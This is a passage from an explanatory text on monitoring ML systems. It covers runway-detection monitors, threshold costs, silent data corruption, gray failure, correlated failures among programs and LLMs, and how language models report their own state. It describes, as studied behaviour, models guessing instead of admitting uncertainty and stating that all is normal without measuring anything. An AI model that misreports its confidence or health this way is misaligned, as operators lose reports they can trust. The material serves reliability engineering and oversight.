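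The images came from LARD, a public collection of runway views, most of them generated with Google Earth Studio. The team kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training images that lay inside the cone. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these, covering 22 runways, and used the remaining 1,458, covering five other runways, for validation.

Three monitors then worked in series:

1. The *ODD monitor* checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone.
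2. The *input monitor* used the same four image properties as Torens and colleagues, and rejected an image if any value was extreme compared with the training images.
3. The *feature monitor* ran after the detector and checked its internal values against boxes built from correct detections.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, with one target runway in each. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. A detection had to match the true outline closely: the area shared by the two boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this standard the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (The reported recall of 78.1% would imply at least 21.9%, so the published figures don't quite agree.)

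The last column below is the error rate among the images that the monitors accept. It isn't in the paper, but can be calculated from the other columns as RH / (1 − SG − AC).

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
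| ODD and feature | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, RH falls by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But the monitors reject 40.8% of the images, and the model was right about most of those. It is wrong about roughly 232 of the 1,310 or so images they accept. That is an error rate of 17.7%, compared with 20.2% for all images, so acceptance by all three monitors is only weak evidence that the model's answer is right.

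RH can fall this far because it is a share of all images, including rejected ones. Rejecting images at random also lowers it, and rejecting every image brings it to zero. The ODD monitor does little better than random rejection. It rejects 20.5% of the images and catches errors amounting to 4.6% of the test set, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught 4.1%. The difference is about ten images, which could easily be due to chance.

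The monitors' combined gains nearly match the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors are complementary. Independent random filters would show the same pattern. Three with these rejection rates would have a combined SG of about 0.086, compared with the measured 0.097. The evidence of skill is strongest for the feature monitor, since about 38% of the images it rejected were errors, nearly twice the base rate. Adding the input monitor to the other two raised AC from 0.203 to 0.311 without making the accepted images any more reliable.

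The benefit of the lower RH depends on what the aircraft does after a rejection. If it can switch to satellite navigation, the monitors halve the number of wrong runway positions that reach the rest of the system. If it has no other source, it loses the runway position in two images out of five. The test also evaluates the ODD monitor only by the detector's errors, not by how well the monitor enforces the written limits.

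### The same monitors on damaged images

In a second experiment, the team altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect the damage. These four cases show how differently the other two monitors behaved:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Input monitor: SG / AC | Feature monitor: SG / AC |
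|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weakest | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.114 |
| Noise, strongest | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 |
| Fog, strongest | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 |

Under the strongest noise, the detector is wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the feature monitor catches errors on only 4.7% of all images. It rejects 46% of the correct answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. The detector is wrong on 89% of the images the monitor accepts, which is higher than its overall error rate, so acceptance is misleading. This is probably because the monitor examines the internal values behind each detected runway. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector returns an empty list and the monitor has nothing to examine, which would be another dead zero.

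The input monitor catches every error under the strongest noise by rejecting every image. Rejecting everything is sensible when the detector is usually wrong, but the monitor also rejects practically every image under the weakest noise, when the detector is right 68% of the time. In the thickest fog it rejects about 95% of the images, although the detector gets 71% right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. But fog isn't rare at every airport, and an aircraft may need a working detector most in bad weather.

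The input monitor can also miss severe damage. Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejects only 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same share as of clean ones (19.1%). The four image properties it checks apparently changed too little to trigger more rejections.

These results come from one small detector and one setting of each monitor. The team excluded LARD's real footage and added the corruptions with software, so the percentages can't predict performance on a real approach. The team also tested each image separately, whereas an aircraft sees a stream of related images. The results still show that a monitor can reduce RH without making accepted answers much more reliable, and that a monitor that does well on clean images can fail on noisy ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical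 deployment.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

If p is the probability that an output is wrong, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Accepting it costs p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed detection. The cheaper choice is to flag the output when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any case with a probability above 1/21, or 4.8%, of being a real problem. Of the four thresholds in the earlier table, 2.33 then gives the least total harm. Counting each false alarm as one unit, its 100 false alarms and 14 misses a day add up to 100 + 14 × 20 = 380 units. If a miss does 200 times as much harm, the best of the four is 1.64, at about 1,500 units a day.

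The probability p must reflect how often failures occur where the system operates. Suppose half the examples in a test set were failures, and a monitor calibrated on that set gives an input a 90% probability of failure, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 50 of 10,000 inputs fail in operation, the odds become 9 × 50/9,950, or about 0.045, and the probability is 4.3%. That's below the 4.8% limit, so the monitor should not raise an alarm, even though its original estimate was 90%. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, also calls for a higher threshold when a detector trained on data with 75% faults moves to a setting with 15%.

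Cost ratios are hard to agree on when a miss could kill someone, and the formula assumes that staff can handle every alarm. *Partial VOROS* (2025) therefore selects hospital alert systems over a range of cost ratios, with limits on the number of alarms and the share that may be false. If the staff in the earlier example can check at most 150 alarms a day, they can't use the 1.64 threshold, whatever the cost ratio. Raising it to 2.33 would add nine missed cases a day, which the hospital or company could weigh against the cost of hiring more staff.

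Aviation engineers usually start with a risk budget instead of a cost ratio. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from satellite navigation to a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The corners provide eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. Software finds the best-fitting position and orientation and measures how far the predicted corners still disagree with the runway's known shape. If the network's errors follow the normal distribution it reports, the squared disagreement exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2).

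The permitted rate of false alarms determines the threshold, which is 9.2 for one false alarm in 100 images and 23.0 for one in 100,000. If a fault shifts the disagreement by five standard deviations, the monitor misses it about 2% of the time with a threshold of 9.2 and about 38% of the time with a threshold of 23.0.

A second budget covers the risk of a dangerous undetected error. The software uses it to calculate a *protection level*, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the monitor has missed a fault. If this bound exceeds the largest tolerable error, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. The calculation requires the rate at which each fault occurs. Satellite navigation has years of records on fault rates, but Bruvik and colleagues found no comparable data for neural networks and had to assume a rate.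 With four corners, the method can handle only one faulty corner at a time.

The false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the network's estimate of its own errors. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, tested an earlier version of the monitor on LARD images. The monitor clearly separated normal predictions from those in which they had moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres. But the network was slightly overconfident, and they suggested increasing its error estimates by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 100 would give about four in 100, and a threshold meant to give one in 100,000 would give about one in 3,000.

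### How thresholds age

A threshold suits inputs like those that developers used to set it. Suppose poorer light in winter raises the scores of ordinary inputs by 0.5. With the threshold still at 1.64, the monitor's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.7%, or about 1,265 false alarms a day. If scores fell instead, the monitor would miss more cases, and operators might welcome the drop in alarms.

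Even a change of test set can greatly alter the false-alarm rate. The launcher study's rate doubled from 3% to 6% on a second test set, although the first figure rests on only two false alarms. In software checking, *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) found that the rate rose from 9.5% on its benchmark to 14.9% on older, real files. Knowing how common the faults were in those files was therefore not enough to predict precision.

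Operators can add a drift detector, which also has a threshold, to compare recent inputs with a reference sample. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that such detectors can raise frequent alerts when they run continuously on many variables, even if the false-alarm rate for each variable is acceptable. If a program tests 20 independent variables a day at a 5% rate, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In a 30-day month in which nothing has changed, it would raise false alerts on about 19 days.

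The threshold can also adapt. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this on simulated robots. With a fixed threshold, the share of successful runs that set off an alarm ranged from 8.2% to 23.2% across the test suites. A threshold that adjusted after each successful run kept the share between 8.2% and 8.9%, but the share still reached 19% to 37% when several conditions changed together.

Adjusting the limit only after successful runs was essential. When the software also adjusted it after failures, the limit gradually shifted until many failures counted as normal. False alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of the failing runs, compared with 94% under the original rule. An adaptive monitor therefore needs independent information about whether the system succeeded. A robot's operator can often see whether it picked up the cup, but a hospital may not learn for weeks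 that a discharge summary was wrong.

A change in the input distribution doesn't always require a new threshold or model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes acting only when drift coincides with a measured loss of reliability. According to the paper, a moderate shift may only distort the model's probabilities, which developers can recalibrate, while a severe one may require retraining. Developers again need correct answers to measure the loss of reliability. Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording the system's inputs, labelling them afterwards and repeating the evaluation periodically.

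The labelled sample has to include inputs for which the monitor raised no alarm. Operators discover false alarms when they investigate them, but missed detections stay hidden among thousands of accepted inputs, so a team that reviews only alarms will tend to raise the threshold. Finding missed detections is slow. In the example of 10,000 inputs a day, staff who check 100 randomly chosen inputs without alarms each day would find about one missed detection every 19 days.

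## Why a faulty system's report of its own health can be wrong

The error rates above apply to a working monitor. If a monitor's hardware or software fails, it may stop raising alarms, which looks the same as a day without problems. Engineers therefore build systems that test themselves and report the result, often as a green light or an "OK" in a log. But the part that runs the test may share the fault, so its result also needs checking.

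### Self-tests and their coverage

A *known-answer test* gives a part an input for which the developers have stored the correct output. The shuttle's computer could run one stored street image through its pedestrian detector every minute and compare the resulting boxes with the stored ones. A mismatch means something has changed; for example, the file of model weights may be damaged. A match is weaker evidence that the system is healthy, because the stored image never passes through the lens and the test would succeed even if the lens were covered.

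A *watchdog timer* is a separate counter that restarts the computer if a program hangs. It counts down from, say, 500 milliseconds, and the program resets it on every cycle. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and the computer restarts. But if a programmer puts the reset in a background routine that runs independently of the main program, the main program can hang for hours without triggering a restart.

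A *heartbeat* works similarly over a network. The system sends a short message at fixed intervals, and another machine raises an alarm if several fail to arrive. A steady heartbeat shows little more than that the sender can still send messages.

The *coverage* of a test is the share of faults that it reveals:

c = faults the test reveals / all faults that occur

Coverage, the share of faults that tests detect, is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the faults. Developers often estimate it by introducing faults deliberately, but this measures coverage only for the faults they thought of. *ITHICA* (2026) used real faults, on 20 servers that Google had set aside with confirmed defects. Each had failed at least one functional test by Google or the processor's maker. In the study's own experiments, the functional tests together detected errors on 14 of the 20 servers, or 70%. True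 coverage may well be lower, because this selection excludes defects that no test reveals.

### Silent data corruption

In *silent data corruption* (SDC), faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit errors, which used to be engineers' main worry. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that SDC could affect Gemini's training every one to two weeks. These figures don't measure how many of a deployed model's answers are wrong.

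A processor that silently corrupts data can keep sending heartbeats and resetting its watchdog. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that this corruption also bypasses error-correcting codes, which store extra bits alongside each number so that hardware can detect a later change. If a faulty circuit multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 40, the memory stores 40 with the correct extra bits for 40, so the code detects no error.

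Many programs check for infinity or for "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, but this check misses other kinds of corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of simulated faults in a graphics processor, also counted results that had turned into zero or had some bits flipped, and these can look like ordinary numbers. In the common 32-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn 2 into 4, 32 or 0. If the corrupted number is a class score, the softmax function still converts it into a valid probability.

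Checksums can catch many of these errors, because neural networks spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. Take two small tables:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this pair by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. These must equal the column sums of AB. If the processor returned 51 instead of 50, the second column would add up to 73 instead of 72, revealing the error. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes a billion products and the check takes about a million.

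With decimal fractions, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy processor, so developers need a threshold and must again balance missed errors against false alarms. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method that needs no threshold for models that calculate with whole numbers and can also locate the wrong entry. As in any checksum scheme, a fault in the checking step itself can still cause a false alarm.

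Data centres also test their processors periodically. Meta (2022) compared short tests that run alongside normal work with longer ones that run while a server is already out of service. Within 15 days, the short tests found 70% of the corruptions that the longer ones might take about six months to find. Only the longer tests found the other 30%. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance, reports that standard artificial test programs miss some defective processors. A defect may appear only with particular data, or when the chip is hot and busy, so passing a test on an idle machine is limited evidence that the machine will work correctly under load.

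### Gray failure

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe a related problem in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They define *gray failure* as when at least one application using a system detects that the system is unhealthy, while the system's own observer finds it healthy. For example, the part of a server that handles requests may be stuck while the part that sends heartbeats works normally. Customers then get no service, but the recovery software doesn't act because the heartbeats still arrive.

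In one type of incident, a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. Each virtual machine could still pass its heartbeat to a program on the same physical computer, which forwarded it over a working connection. The manager in charge of recovery received every heartbeat, and nothing happened until a customer complained.

A false report can also trigger the wrong action. In another incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a resource-reporting bug hid this from the storage manager. The manager kept sending the server data until it crashed. After a restart the server appeared healthy, so the manager sent it more data and it crashed again. When a failure detector finally took the server out of service, the load on the remaining servers grew, and more of them failed in the same way.

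AI services can also fail in this way. In 2025, infrastructure faults degraded some of Claude's answers while the service kept responding. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring what users experience, for instance by sending test traffic between servers over the network that applications use. The equivalent for a hosted model is to send a question with a known answer to the same public address that customers use. However, frequent test traffic adds load to a system that may already be working poorly.

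### Reporting a command instead of a state

On 28 March 1979, a status light misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as expected when pressure in the cooling system rose, but failed to close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its October 1979 report that the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other indications that it was still open. Coolant escaped for over two hours.

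The operators also thought the system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the full supply would have prevented damage to the reactor core even with the valve stuck open.

A self-test of the light would not have helped, because the light correctly showed the signal its designers had connected it to. Software can easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the shuttle's computer detects an obstacle, orders the brakes to engage and immediately displays "braking". The message shows only that the computer gave the order. To report that the shuttle is braking, the computer has to measure the result, for example by checking that the wheels are slowing down. Likewise, it should display "backup camera active" only while fresh images are arriving from that camera.

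Showing both the valve's commanded position and its measured position is better still, since "commanded closed, measured open" identifies a stuck valve. The measurement can also be wrong, but with a measurement, a single fault is less likely to affect both the valve and its indicator.

### What an "OK" is worth

If 1% of 10,000 machines are faulty at any given moment and the self-test reveals 90% of faults, 90 of the 100 faulty machines report a fault and the other 10 report "OK". If the 9,900 healthy machines all report "OK" too, 10 of the 9,910 machines that report "OK" are faulty. An "OK" report therefore lowers the operator's estimate of the risk that a machine is faulty from 1% to about 0.1%.

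Now suppose faults usually disable the reporter, so it reveals only 20% of them. Then 80 of the 9,980 machines that report "OK" are faulty, or 0.8%. The operator already knew the risk was 1%, so an "OK" adds almost no information.

With a fault rate q, coverage c and no false alarms, the general formula is

P(fault | OK) = q(1 − c) / (q(1 − c) + 1 − q)

Coverage can fall this far in service even if developers measured 90% in the laboratory. It equals the share of faults that leave the reporter working, multiplied by the share of those faults that the reporter reveals. Developers who introduce faults into a camera while the test software runs on a healthy computer measure only the second share. If the reporter keeps working after just 22% of real faults, coverage is 0.22 × 0.90, or about 20%.

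Repeating the test may not help. A second run might catch a fault that comes and goes, but if the same 10 faulty machines pass every time, a machine that has reported "OK" ten times still has a 0.1% chance of being faulty. Adding a second reporter with 90% coverage lowers that risk to 0.01% if it misses faults independently of the first, because only one faulty machine in the 10,000 then gets past both. If both reporters miss the same faults, the risk stays at 0.1%.

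### Units that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, asked when a group of units can identify its own faulty members by testing one another. In their model, a healthy unit always reports the true condition of the unit it tests. A faulty unit may report anything, including the truth. If at most t units are faulty and someone can see all the reports, identifying every faulty unit requires at least

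n ≥ 2t + 1

units in total. With n = 1, the formula gives t = 0, so a system that can only test itself can't be relied on to identify even one fault.

Two units that test each other aren't enough to locate a single fault either. Suppose each reports that the other is faulty. One report is true and the other is false, but the reports would be the same whichever unit had the fault. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the faulty unit can keep giving the same answer.

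A third unit settles the question. The table shows what each test reports for each possible fault:

| Test | If A is faulty | If B is faulty | If C is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tests B | Anything | Faulty | Healthy |
| A tests C | Anything | Healthy | Faulty |
| B tests A | Faulty | Anything | Healthy |
| B tests C | Healthy | Anything | Faulty |
| C tests A | Faulty | Healthy | Anything |
| C tests B | Healthy | Faulty | Anything |

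Suppose three units, A, B and C, test each other, and only one is faulty. If A is faulty, B and C report each other healthy. If either B or C were the faulty unit, the other would be healthy and would report the fault. So both are healthy, and their reports on A are reliable. This reasoning fails if two units are faulty. A and B might both be faulty, report each other healthy and report C faulty. The results would look the same as when only C is faulty.

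The same reasoning shows why 2t units are too few for any t. Suppose the units form two groups of t, and each unit reports that the members of its own group are healthy and the members of the other are faulty. Either group could be the faulty one, and the reports can't show which.

If every unit tests every other, 2t + 1 units are enough to identify up to t faulty ones. At least t + 1 units are healthy, and these all report one another healthy, so some t + 1 units form a loop in which each reports the next one healthy. Any such loop contains only healthy units. If one were faulty, the unit that reported it healthy would also have to be faulty, and so on round the loop, giving t + 1 faulty units, more than the assumed maximum. The reports from the units in the loop are therefore correct and identify every faulty unit.

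Preparata and colleagues also proved that to identify up to t faulty units, at least t others must test each unit, and found arrangements that use exactly that many. Five units can identify two faults with 10 tests instead of the 20 needed for every unit to test every other. If engineers can repair units one at a time, five tests arranged in a ring always identify at least one faulty unit when one or two are faulty.

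The result depends on strong assumptions. Healthy units must have tests that catch every fault, which silent data corruption makes doubtful. The number of faults must also have a known limit, but a failed power supply or a shared software bug can cause enough faults at once to exceed any such limit. Whatever collects the reports must also be reliable.

### Treating silence as a fault

The live zero on a plant sensor lets an operator recognize a dead wire as a fault, and a similar rule can improve a status report. In the example with 20% coverage, 80 faulty machines raised no alarm. Suppose 60 of these faults stop the reporter completely and 20 leave it sending a false "OK". With a warning light that comes on only for faults, all 80 machines look healthy. If each machine must instead send an "OK" every second and the operator treats a missing one as a fault, only the 20 sending a false "OK"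 still look healthy. The chance that a machine that looks healthy is faulty falls from 0.8% to 0.2%.

Lost messages then cause false alarms. If 1% of the healthy machines are temporarily disconnected, the operator sees 99 false alarms alongside the 60 real faults. The message should also contain something that a frozen sender can't produce, such as an increasing counter and the result of the latest known-answer test. Otherwise a frozen sender could repeat an old "OK" indefinitely.

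### Designs that stop when their parts disagree

A *fail-silent* unit either gives a correct output or gives none. Engineers can approximate one by running two computers side by side and comparing their outputs. A mismatch doesn't show which computer is wrong, but that doesn't matter if the system can safely stop using both.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that compared the outputs of two different programs. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing flaps and slats with programs running on separate processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to continue and land safely. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if the two programs gave different results.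 These designs work because there is a safe alternative when the programs disagree. A train is safe once it stops, but an aircraft in the air needs a way to keep flying.

Stopping completely also makes a fault easier to work around. In the networks that Huang and colleagues describe, traffic automatically avoids a switch that has crashed, but not one that occasionally loses data. If a request contacts m servers through n equivalent switches chosen at random, the chance that it uses a particular switch is

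1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

With 4 switches and 10 servers, that is 94%, so one unreliable switch affects nearly every request. Adding switches can make the service less reliable, because nearly every request still uses all of them and more of them can go wrong.

### Separate monitors and simple fallbacks

Comparing two outputs can't detect an error that both share. A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables both a component and the monitor meant to catch that component's errors. For example, the shuttle's detector and a monitor that reads the same camera both fail when the lens fogs up. A monitor that reads the detector's internal values can also fail with it, as the runway feature monitor did under heavy noise.

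A more independent monitor would have its own laser scanner, processor, power supply and connection to the brakes. Thick fog can still impair both a camera and a laser scanner, so designers need to look for conditions that can impair both the system and its monitor, as well as parts they share.

Reliability engineers often describe this overlap with a number β, the share of one part's failures that also disable the other. If each part fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

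βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 1% and β = 0, the result is 0.01%. With β = 10%, it is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so making each part slightly better on its own hardly helps.

The fallback should be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. For the shuttle, it could be a short program that brakes whenever the laser scanner detects an object within a fixed distance ahead. At speed v, with reaction time r and braking deceleration a, the shuttle needs a distance of

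d = vr + v² / (2a)

At 20 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle's stopping distance is about 10.5 metres. A trigger distance of 12 metres leaves a small margin, and engineers can check this rule far more completely than a neural network. But the proof depends on its assumptions. On ice, the deceleration might be 0.5 metres per second squared and the stopping distance nearly 34 metres. Even a verified fallback therefore has validated limits, and the shuttle must slow down before it exceeds them.

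### Whether separately built checkers fail independently

Knight and Leveson tested the popular assumption that programs written by different people fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked independently, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

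The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Some of the students made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, several tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line.

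Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original conclusion covered only one small program. Knight and Leveson claimed that calculations based on independence can overstate the benefit of using several versions, not that using several versions is useless.

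Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 versions passed the same kind of entry test. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. They calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

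Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor version accounts for over half of all the single-version failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of these groups failed because at least two members had made the same mistake.

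Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 95%. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain expected from independence. Changing the prompt made little difference. Shared failures were more common on extreme inputs, where a second check would be most useful.

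Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model.

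Choosing better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, and that some models from different companies made almost identical errors. Nogueira and colleagues instead measured whether models failed the same software tests, and found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Because the two studies measured different things, an operator would have to measure the overlap on the task at hand.

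Shared errors matter even more when one language model checks another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model adopts the most errors from the source whose mistakes match its own, when all sources have equal error rates. Suppose the first model gets 10% of questions wrong, and the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers it already favours and 20% of the others. The checker then accepts wrong answers to 8% of all questions if the two models make the same mistakes, and to 2% if they share none.

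Where failures must be extremely rare, testing can't establish that a system and its monitor fail independently. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither experiments nor expert judgment can justify assuming independence in such cases. If a system and its monitor each fail in one hour out of 10,000, independence implies that both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. After a year of continuous operation without a joint failure, the operator can be 95% confident only that joint failures happen less often than about once in 2,900 hours.

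## What language models can say about their own state

An operator can ask a language model in plain words whether it is working properly. The model generates its answer one token at a time, as it does all its text, so it can produce "all systems are working normally" without measuring anything. To judge such an answer, the operator has to work out where the information in it could have come from.

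Suppose the hospital's staff ask their model whether it is sure of a dose, whether the drug database responded, and whether it is running at full numerical precision.

The model may hold information about the dose internally. Probes can often predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right, at least on familiar tasks, so the activations seem to contain something like a degree of certainty, though the model's words may not reflect it.

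Information about the database is in the model's *context*, the text and images it receives as input. When a query fails, the surrounding software normally adds an error message to the context, and the model can read that message like any other text.

The model has no comparable source of information about its numerical precision. Engineers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. If a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.75, every later calculation uses 0.75, and the model has no copy of the old value to compare it with. The model may also be unable to tell how fast it is running. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists an optional fast mode for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, and the text that the model reads could be identical in both modes. An operator can write such facts into the model's instructions, but then the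 model only repeats them, including any that are out of date. Models that aren't told their own names sometimes get them wrong.

Rounding to lower precision changes a model's activations slightly, so the model might in principle detect it. An experimenter could test this by running the model at two precisions in random order and asking it which is in use. A model that can't detect the difference would be right about half the time.

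### Stated confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability a model gives to "true" is called P(True). The larger models were well calibrated on varied multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions had the right format. P(True) also gave encouraging results on open-ended tasks, and it improved when the model could first look at many of its own answers.

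The second method trains the model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before it proposes one. The predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were less well calibrated there. Probes have a similar weakness on new subjects.

These results are dated, and they concern probabilities calculated under controlled conditions. A clinician using a chat window usually gets a sentence such as "I'm fairly sure", which can change with the wording of the question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with its response when asked whether it knows the answer. In one example, the model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal when asked directly, but replied that it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another, it replied that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a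 detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. A training method called ESMA made the responses consistent in both examples.

Consistent responses can still be wrong, just as a wrong dose repeated in every answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers, by rewarding guesses, have trained models not to report their uncertainty.

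Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements first arise in the initial stage of training, when a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Where nothing in the data distinguishes true statements from false ones, the model will produce some false ones. For example, if the training text mentions the date of a minor treaty only once, and the model can't work it out from any pattern, many other dates would look equally plausible. They therefore treat these errors as ordinary mistakes in sorting statements into true and false.

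The other part explains why the errors persist after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely used tests scored this way, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench.

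A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs w points and the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)w

This is above zero only if p > w/(1 + w). With w = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with w = 3, when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows how much the scoring matters. (A *system card* is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model.) OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and reported the shares of right and wrong answers. The table assumes that the remaining responses gave no answer, and adds the score per 100 questions with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

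| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August version | 46% | 49% | 5% | 46 | −3 |
| GPT-5, October version | 44% | 52% | 4% | 44 | −8 |
| A model that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, both versions score worse than a model that answers nothing. They were wrong about half the time but declined to answer only about one in 20 questions. SimpleQA is a hard test, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary questions, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

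Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are scored, because adding a few new hallucination tests would leave the main incentive in place. I expect this to help, but it can't solve the whole problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a separate cause: the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones. New scoring also can't help where the model's activations contain no sign that an answer is doubtful.

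OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake. This gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the model's stated confidence is any better at indicating which of its answers are wrong.

### Taking away the image or breaking the tool

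A language model's stated confidence is hard to check in deployment because nobody knows the right answer yet. Its reports about its context are easier to test, because an experimenter can introduce a fault and so know what the model should report.

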